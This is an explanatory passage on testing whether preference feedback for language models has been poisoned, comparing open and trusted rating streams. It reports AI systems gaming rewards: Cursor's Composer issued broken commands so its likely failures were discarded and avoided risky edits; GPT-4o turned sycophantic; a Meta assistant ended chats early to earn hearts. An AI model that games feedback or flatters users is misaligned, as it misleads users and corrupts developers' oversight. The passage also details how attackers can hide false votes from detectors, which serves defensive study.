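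Carter's explanation does not work as well for the bad reviews. It would require TripAdvisor's users to dislike a hotel more than Expedia's users do because the hotel next door has a small owner, which guests can rarely see. Adjusting for measured characteristics also changed these estimates much less. The overall effect of having a neighbour rose from 1.2 to 1.9 points, and the reduction in bad reviews associated with a large-owner neighbour shrank only from 3.1 to 2.5 points.

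A hotel has no reason to post bad reviews of itself, and its competitors have no reason to praise it. Consistent with this, a hotel's own ownership had no significant effect on its gap in bad reviews, and its neighbours' characteristics had no significant effect on its gap in five-star reviews. Different tastes on the two sites would be unlikely to produce this pattern by chance.

Two further checks gave weaker support. Replacing Expedia with Orbitz, another booking site, produced similar results, but some effects were smaller. The pattern was also less clear among people who had posted only one TripAdvisor review, although single-use accounts are the easiest way to cheat. Mayzlin and colleagues suggest that the smaller sample was noisier, that TripAdvisor may have removed some of these reviews, and that sophisticated cheats may avoid such accounts. The evidence for fake criticism of competitors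 is stronger than that for fake praise.

### Using motives to check preference feedback

A developer without a clean earlier window can use this method, because a long-running attack that cancels out of D may still show up in a comparison of topics where an attacker has more to gain with topics where an attacker has less to gain.

Suppose a developer compares answers that recommend a single option with answers that discuss several. On questions about accounting software, where a vendor could profit, single recommendations win 60% of open comparisons and 50% of trusted ones. On questions about national parks, they win 53% and 50%. The gap between the streams is 7 points larger for software. That could be a sign of a long-running attack, or open users may particularly want a quick decision about software. The developer can also check comparisons that a vendor has no reason to influence, such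 as those between two answers that recommend the same product. If the streams also differ more on software there, a general difference in taste becomes more likely.

The method requires a good guess about who might cheat and why. Ownership records gave Mayzlin and colleagues a reasonable guide to hotels' motives, but someone attacking a language model might want to promote a product, spread a political claim or simply cause damage.

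The hotel study also found a pattern on average across hotels and did not identify individual cheats. The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor and 42 on Expedia, so the gap between its shares of bad reviews on the two sites has a standard error of about 7 points. At a single hotel, an effect of 4.7 points would be indistinguishable from noise. A developer who wants to act on one topic needs many more judgements about that topic than the study had reviews of each hotel.

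The developer has one advantage over someone comparing hotel reviews, because trusted raters can judge exactly the same stored responses as open users. Expedia and TripAdvisor reviewers described different stays, perhaps in different rooms or seasons, which could create a gap between the two sites' ratings without any manipulation.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

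Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of people using the old one. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the new model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

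Some of the company's expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable user data over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the user data outweighed the testers' doubts.

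Users began complaining as soon as the update was out. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

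### Disagreement without an attacker

Nobody has suggested that false votes caused the favourable results. OpenAI did not publish win rates for its users and testers, so D cannot be calculated, but the two groups clearly reached different judgements. The most likely explanation is that people reward flattery in the moment even if, on reflection, they would not want a flattering assistant. The evidence for this is indirect, because the people who complained after the release were not necessarily those who had liked the model in the test.

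A trusted stream might not have revealed the problem. If OpenAI had verified a random sample of users and asked them which answer they would rather receive, those users would probably have liked the flattery as much as everyone else did. D would then have been near zero, and the change would have looked like honest drift.

Paid annotators can have the same weakness. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a reward model can learn from such data to score agreement highly, and how further training can then amplify the tendency to agree.

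Experts who apply a written standard are more likely to object to flattery. If they were the trusted raters, D could be large even if every open vote was honest. The developer would have found a real problem but would be wrong to call it poisoning.

One way to separate the two problems is to have trusted raters choose twice, first quickly, as an ordinary user would, and then after checking the facts and considering the consequences. Suppose flattering answers rise from 50% to 60% in the open stream and in the raters' quick choices, but stay at 50% in their considered ones. D is 0 points for the quick choices, so there is no sign of false votes. It is 10 points for the considered choices, which suggests that ordinary feedback rewards something people would reject on reflection.

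The withdrawal also shows how hard it can be to find a clean baseline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was itself too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A test that used feedback from that version as its earlier window would have treated some of the flattery as normal.

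### What other companies have disclosed

Meta measured a similar conflict in its general-purpose assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would give a response a heart emoji, which they did for about one message in 1,000. The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant, changing only the weight given to this prediction, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

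| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on expert annotators' comparisons, so it is only an indirect substitute for a trusted stream, and its percentages cannot be subtracted from the change in hearts. Still, the two measures moved in opposite directions even though there was no attack. Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and the version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes in several messages in a row.

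Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, but they left adversarial examples in the training data and relied on a separate safety reward to limit the damage. The safety reward may help against votes for dangerous answers, but it would do little against false votes for a harmless-looking preference, such as one brand over another.

Meta's more recent system for social chat characters already has many of the parts needed for differential shift testing. Nie and colleagues describe how trained annotators judge responses in conversations sampled from real traffic, much as trusted raters would judge stored open comparisons. The team also caps each character at 3% of the selected conversations. The cap is meant to keep the data varied, but it would also limit an attacker who flooded the system with conversations involving one character.

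Each of Meta's A/B tests of these characters lasted seven days, which may be too short to see how people adapt to a model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can improve its results without answering any given prompt better, for example by suggesting easy follow-up tasks or discouraging users from trying hard ones. Trusted raters who see only the new prompts may agree that the answers are good, leaving D near zero. Also giving them a fixed set of older prompts would show whether the model had improved or the questions had become easier.

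Some companies now update their models much faster than a trusted panel could check them. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. They report that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test of the method, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

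Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor collected its feedback. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the editing rate falling and changed the reward. A developer running differential shift tests should likewise monitor how much feedback it discards from each stream.

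At one release every five hours, the developer could release more than 30 versions in a week. Detecting a 5-point shift takes roughly 1,570 trusted comparisons, and collecting that many for every version would be impractical. The developer could instead test a longer window and keep a copy of the last version whose training data passed.

Faulty rewards can also come from the developer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins and similar creatures because of a reward meant to encourage its optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which helped the company find the cause. No user had cast a false vote, so comparing open and trusted votes would not have identified the faulty reward. The habit also spread to responses without that personality. A poisoned slice might have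 similar effects, so a developer who discovers one after training should also check the model's behaviour on other topics.

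## What two streams cannot tell apart

In both the hotel study and the ChatGPT update, differences in taste among honest people could explain at least part of the disagreement between the two sources. Every large D is ambiguous in the same way, because false votes may have moved the open stream, or honest open users may have changed their minds faster than the trusted raters did. Collecting more votes of the same kind will not show which happened.

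### Two explanations for the same votes

The later open stream is a mixture of honest and false votes. Let f be the poisoned fraction, h the win rate of short answers among honest open votes, and q their win rate among false ones. Then

later open win rate = (1 − f)h + fq = h + f(q − h).

Suppose the earlier window and the trusted stream contain no false votes. Subtracting the earlier open win rate and the trusted shift gives

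D = f(q − h) + (honest open shift − trusted shift).

The term f(q − h) is the effect of poisoning, and the term in brackets is the difference in honest drift. The equal-drift assumption sets the bracketed term to zero. Without that assumption, the four win rates determine only the sum of the two terms.

In the running example, the open win rate rose from 52% to 58% and the trusted one from 50% to 51%. Two quite different worlds produce these figures:

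| | Drift world | Attack world |
|---|---|---|
| Shift among honest open users | 6 points | 1 point |
| Shift among trusted raters | 1 point | 1 point |
| Later honest open win rate | 58% | 53% |
| False votes among 100,000 later open votes | 0 | 10,638, all for short answers |
| Later open win rate | 58% | 58% |
| D | 5 points | 5 points |

There are also worlds in between. If honest open users moved by 3 points, a poisoned fraction of 6.7% would account for the rest.

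A vote drawn at random from the later open stream has a 58% chance of favouring the short answer in both the drift world and the attack world. If the votes are independent, any set of votes is therefore equally likely in both worlds, and any rule based on the votes will report an attack equally often in both. A rule that detects the attack 80% of the time will also falsely report one 80% of the time when users are honest. Even a million trusted comparisons would not help, because they would only measure the trusted raters' shift more precisely, and that shift is 1 point in both worlds.

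Dividing the votes into slices does not avoid the problem, because the same two worlds exist within each slice.

### A minimum number of false votes, but no maximum

The report earlier converted D into a poisoned fraction of about 11% by supposing that every false vote backed short answers. Without that supposition, the figure becomes a minimum. Under equal drift, the honest open win rate in the later window is 53%, so

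f = 5 / (q − 53),

with q in percent. The fraction is smallest when q is 100%, which gives 5/47, or 10.6%. If only 80% of the false votes favour short answers, f is 18.5%. If 63% do, it is 50%.

An attacker might cast votes against its own aim to look like an ordinary user, or because it cares about only some of the comparisons. In the extreme case, every later open vote could be false, with 58% favouring short answers. D can even be zero with any number of false votes, as long as they split the way honest votes do. Such votes don't damage this win rate, but they may do damage in a slice the developer has not examined, or give the accounts a history of normal behaviour to use later. D therefore measures how far false votes have moved a win rate, but gives little information about how many accounts are fake.

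The minimum also depends on equal drift. If honest open users may have moved up to m points further than trusted raters, it falls to

(D − m) / (D − m + 42),

where 42 is the percentage of later open votes for long answers. With an m of 1.5 points, the minimum is 7.7%. With an m of 5 points, it is zero.

### Other ways the test can mislead

An attacker with accounts in both streams can hide an attack, as the section on trusted streams explained, and one with accounts only in the trusted stream can make an honest change look like an attack. Suppose honest tastes moved by 6 points in both groups, which should raise the trusted win rate from 50% to 56%. If about 9% of the later trusted votes are false and all of those favour long answers, the rate rises only to 51%. The genuine change would then look like an attack involving more than 10,000 false votes, although the attacker cast only about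 180, which takes four accounts at 50 votes per rater. The attacker succeeds if the developer responds by rejecting the open votes.

If a company runs advertisements against long-winded chatbots and persuades people in both streams, their votes for short answers are honest and D stays near zero. "Drift" is then the correct verdict under the definitions used here, though the developer may still dislike how the change came about. If the advertisements reach most open users but few trusted raters, D will be large even though nobody has voted dishonestly.

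The assistant can change what its users want. People who use a model trained to write short answers may get used to them and vote for them more often. If the trusted raters use the assistant too, both streams move together. If the trusted raters are annotators who never use it, only the open stream moves, and D may look like poisoning. One way to measure this effect is to keep a random group of users on an older version for some months, then ask both groups to judge the same stored responses. Because users were assigned to versions at random, a difference in the groups' votes beyond sampling error reflects the model's influence.

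This feedback loop can also turn an old attack into real drift. Suppose false votes taught the model to prefer short answers, the attacker then stopped, and honest people in both groups grew used to them. Comparing a window before the attack with one after it would show that both streams had moved alike.

An attack can cancel drift. When trusted raters share the drift, the attack makes D negative, as in the earlier example where D was −5 points. When only open users drift, D can stay at zero despite the attack. Suppose newcomers raise the honest open win rate from 52% to 57% while a standing trusted panel stays at 50%. If an attacker casts just under 9% of the later open votes, all for long answers, the open win rate stays at 52%. Since neither stream has moved, the developer has no reason to investigate.

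### Attacks during a real change

An attacker can also wait for a real change in preferences and exaggerate it. This would gain nothing if both streams drifted equally, because shared drift cancels out of D, but equal drift is least likely when tastes are changing quickly. Open users may react to a news story a week before the trusted raters do, so a temporary gap is normal, and false votes can be mistaken for part of it.

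Korycki and Krawczyk address attacks of this kind with a single stream and no trusted data. They distinguish instance-based poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts individual examples, from concept-based poisoning, in which the false examples form a coherent pattern. They expect instance-based poisoning to slow or exaggerate a system's adaptation to a real change, whereas concept-based poisoning can also trigger a false detection or hide the change completely. Thousands of votes that consistently favour short answers are closer to concept-based poisoning.

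Their detector is the reconstruction network described in the first section, a restricted Boltzmann machine. It processes examples in batches of 25 to 100, fits a trend to its recent reconstruction errors and tests whether the trend in one batch helps predict the trend in the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift. To protect the network from poisoned data, one addition limits the influence of extreme examples on training, and another models noise and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

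No benchmark streams with known attacks existed, so Korycki and Krawczyk added attacks to 12 existing streams, six artificial and six real, on subjects from particle physics to network intrusion. Each stream had between 1 million and 9.6 million examples. They either changed 5% to 25% of the labels at random or inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. Every detector was paired with the same type of decision tree and controlled when the tree updated. The table shows each detector's robustness score, averaged over the 12 streams.

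| Attack | Labels available | New detector | Best of five existing detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels | All | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Changed labels | 5% to 30% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| False patterns | All | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| False patterns | 5% to 30% | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The score's formula defines a relative loss of accuracy, yet the paper treats higher values as better, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the differences. The new detector came first on all 12 streams under both attacks. Korycki and Krawczyk report that the false patterns, though never more than 2.5% of a stream, eventually made the decision tree less accurate than random guessing with every existing detector. Without its two protections, the new network did only slightly better than the older methods.

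Without trusted data, the method relies on attacks being small and recognisable. Korycki and Krawczyk also assume that attacks come and go, while a real change becomes more common as the stream continues. An attacker who casts 10% of the votes throughout a year would not fit this assumption. The examples in their streams have between 3 and 631 features that might look odd, whereas a false vote for a short answer looks exactly like an honest one. Their simulated attackers also did not adapt to the detector, whereas a determined attacker would.

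### Checking whether honest tastes move together

During a suspected attack, nobody can observe the honest open shift directly. The developer can only check how the gap between the streams behaved earlier, by calculating D for each pair of successive windows before the suspected attack. If the gap stayed steady through product launches, holidays and news stories, equal drift is more believable. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog recommends a long history over a short one because differences in trends have more time to emerge.

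A steady history still doesn't guarantee that the pattern will continue. Boys and girls have similar average heights until about age 13, when boys start to pull ahead, and no amount of data on younger children would reveal that.

Checks on the history also have low power. Suppose the honest gap grows by 2 points every month. With the running example's sample sizes, a check on one pair of months will detect this growth only about 24% of the time. A test for an attack the following month will then raise a false alarm about 24% of the time because of the same growth, instead of the intended 5%. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports a similar weakness in simulations. With a sample of 1,000, a test of earlier trends detected a divergence of 0.05 standard deviations per period in 63% of runs. For a win rate near 50%, that is 2.5 points per window.

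Passing the check can make a false alarm more likely. Suppose the developer checks February against March, then tests March against April. If the honest gap is growing, the check tends to pass when chance makes the March gap look too small, which also makes the growth from March to April look too large. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* identifies this as the mechanism behind false positives after a passed check. In the example with 2 points of growth a month, the false alarm rate rises from 24% to about 29% among developers whose check passed. Using separate March votes for the check and the test brings the rate back to 24%.

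de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2024), in *Under the null of valid specification, pre-tests cannot make post-test inference liberal*, prove something that sounds like the opposite. If the conditions being checked really hold, confidence intervals remain valid among the cases that pass, though they may be wider than necessary. The two results fit together. Checking does no harm when the streams drift equally, and the trouble comes from unequal drift that the check was too weak to find.

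A developer can apply the earlier equivalence test to the history, so that a small sample makes equal drift harder to establish. For a history of several windows, Dette and Schumann offer tests of the largest past difference, the average difference and the root mean square difference, in which a rise in one month cannot cancel a fall in another. They suggest comparing the smallest margin that the history supports with the estimated effect. With the running example's sample sizes, a pair of quiet windows could not support a margin below about 2.6 points. This would offer limited reassurance, because 2.6 points is more than half of the 5 points the developer wants to explain.

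An equivalence test does not make the later confidence interval for D valid. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, design a check and an interval that work together. The analyst sets a threshold for acceptable past differences in trend. If the estimated past difference exceeds it, the analyst reports no interval at all. Otherwise, with one later window, the interval is

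D ± (estimated past difference + allowance for chance),

where the allowance covers errors in both D and the past difference. The method assumes that if the true past difference is below the threshold, the later one is no larger than the past one. Mikhaeil and Harshaw do not claim that this is any easier to verify than equal drift. They see it as a formal version of what researchers already have in mind when they inspect earlier trends.

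The example is a reform that abolished district councils in parts of Vietnam. Two outcomes, cultural programmes and tap water, passed the check, and the intervals for both included zero. For agricultural centres, the earlier trends differed so much that the method gave no estimate. The method's guarantee holds for large samples in which the true past difference is not too close to the threshold.

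A developer with 2,000 trusted comparisons per window would get a wide interval from this method. Even if both streams drifted equally, the largest of three observed changes in the gap would typically be about 2 points by chance alone. The formula would widen the interval by that amount on each side before allowing for chance.

### Putting a limit on unequal drift

The developer can calculate how unequal the drift would have to be to change the verdict. Suppose D is 4 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7. If honest open users may have drifted up to 1.5 points more or less than trusted raters, the interval for the effect of poisoning widens by 1.5 points on each side and becomes −0.5 to 8.5. It now includes zero, so a modest difference in drift could explain the result.

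In the running example, the same allowance widens the interval from 1.9–8.1 points to 0.4–9.6 points, which still excludes zero. The interval would include zero, and so no longer be evidence of poisoning, once the allowance reached 1.9 points. That threshold is worth reporting alongside D because someone who knows the users can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, base the allowance on past differences in trends. An analyst might assume, for instance, that the later difference is at most twice the largest earlier one. If the gap never changed by more than 1 point between quiet windows, the running example's verdict would still hold if the gap changed by another 1 point, but not if it changed by 2. The past changes are estimates, and the method accounts for their uncertainty, so a short or noisy history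 produces wider limits.

Pooling can make these limits too narrow. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes cases in which a minority of groups have diverging trends that do not show in the overall history. The sensitivity analysis then gives a narrow interval around a biased estimate, so a nonexistent effect appears robust. In feedback, the gap might have been growing on medical questions and shrinking on coding ones. The developer should therefore examine the history of each slice separately. But keeping only the slices with a steady history reintroduces the bias that comes from selecting data because it passed a check, and this needs its own correction.

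An attack that began before the earlier window ended causes a different error by contaminating the baseline. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, studies the equivalent problem in economics, where people respond to a policy before it takes effect. The method lets an analyst vary the size of the early effect and the difference in trends together. Surprisingly, the range of possible answers can narrow when the analyst assumes some early effect, because part of what looked like a difference in past trends may have been the effect itself.

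A developer may find it easier to think about a specific cause of unequal drift than about its size in points. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) describes how to calculate how well an unmeasured trait would have to predict both a person's group and the change in that person's outcome to change the conclusion. For preference feedback, the trait might be enthusiasm for new technology, which could make people both more likely to vote in the open stream and quicker to change their tastes. The method is available in DoubleML, a free Python package.

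### What a few verified answers can recover

In the semi-verified model, a learner has a few verified points and a large dataset of doubtful reliability. Theoretical results on this model appear to allow more than the two-world argument does. Charikar and colleagues reason that false data resembling the honest data can bias the answer only a little, while false data that pull hard in another direction look different enough to be separated out. The learner can then produce a short list of possible answers and use the verified data to choose among them.

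This works best when each contributor supplies many measurements. When more than half the data are honest, Charikar and colleagues can estimate the honest average to within about one standard deviation, ignoring constants. A single vote between two responses has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, so the guarantee is useless for one win rate. False votes also don't stand out, because votes on one question can take only two values.

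Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show how much several ratings per person can help. In their model, each of n items has a correct yes-or-no answer, and each reviewer rates r items chosen at random. A share α of the reviewers are good, meaning that each of their answers is wrong independently with probability at most p. The others can answer in any way, including by working together. A learner who knows the correct answers to a fixed number of random items can recover nearly all the rest if

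α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r.

With no errors, more than half the reviewers must be good if each gives one rating, but just over 1 in 1,024 is enough if each gives ten.

The case of two ratings shows why. Two yes-or-no items have four possible pairs of answers. If more than a quarter of the reviewers are good and make no errors, the correct pair will make up more than a quarter of the ratings, so at least one of the other three must make up less than a quarter. The learner can rule out any pair that falls below a quarter. Doing this for every two items leaves only a few broadly different sets of answers. For example, the data might show that all the items have the same answer but not whether it is yes or no. Verifying one item would then reveal the answer to all of them.

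Meister and Valiant also prove that the limit is exact. If the good share is no higher than the formula's threshold, the other reviewers can make every combination of answers equally common, so the data contain no information. Their method is also impractical when each reviewer rates many items, because the number of reviewers must grow roughly as n^r. For 1,000 items, it needs about a million reviewers if each gives two ratings, and about 10^30 if each gives ten.

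Preferences are a hard case for this theory because honest people disagree. If 53% of honest users prefer the short answer and the theory treats it as correct, each honest user counts as wrong 47% of the time. The required honest share is then 94% with one vote per person and 56% with ten. In the attack world, 89% of the later open votes are honest, which would be enough only with ten votes per person.

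Neither result distinguishes the drift world from the attack world. Both assume that the verified data come from the same population as the good data, which is a stronger condition than equal drift because it rules out a baseline gap. In Meister and Valiant's example, a company surveys a few students to recover students' preferences from a large mixed dataset. The algorithm does not determine whether the other customers are honest. Applied to feedback, it would estimate the preferences of people similar to the trusted raters, and in the drift world it could discard the views of honest open users who had changed their minds.

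### Information that separates the two worlds

Individual voting histories can rule out some explanations. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 later open votes come from accounts that also voted in the earlier window. If users in general changed their minds, short answers should win about 58% of the votes from both old and new accounts. If an attacker created new accounts, short answers should win 53% of the votes from old accounts and 65.5% from new ones. The second pattern would show that established users had barely changed. The developer would then know to investigate the new accounts, though these might belong to honest newcomers who like short answers. An attacker who buys old accounts can make this pattern less clear.

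A third stream helps if its weaknesses differ from those of the other two. Suppose trusted raters pay little attention to technology news and moved by 1 point, while the company's staff, the third stream, follow it closely and moved by 3. If honest open users fall somewhere between these groups, their later win rate was between 53% and 55%. Ignoring sampling error, false votes then account for 3 to 5 points of the open shift, and the poisoned fraction is at least 6.7%. If the staff had moved by 6 points instead, the drift world would be much more plausible. A second panel recruited the same way as the first would help less, because it would probably differ from open users in the same way.

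Known motives can help, as they did in the hotel study, because an attack, unlike a general difference in taste, should be concentrated where somebody stands to gain.

Verifying a random sample of the people who cast the later open votes would give the most direct evidence. Their win rate should be about 58% in the drift world and 53% in the attack world. Because these people come from the open stream, there is no baseline gap to remove or earlier window to match. About 780 independent verified votes would distinguish the two worlds with 80% power, if refusals do not distort the sample.
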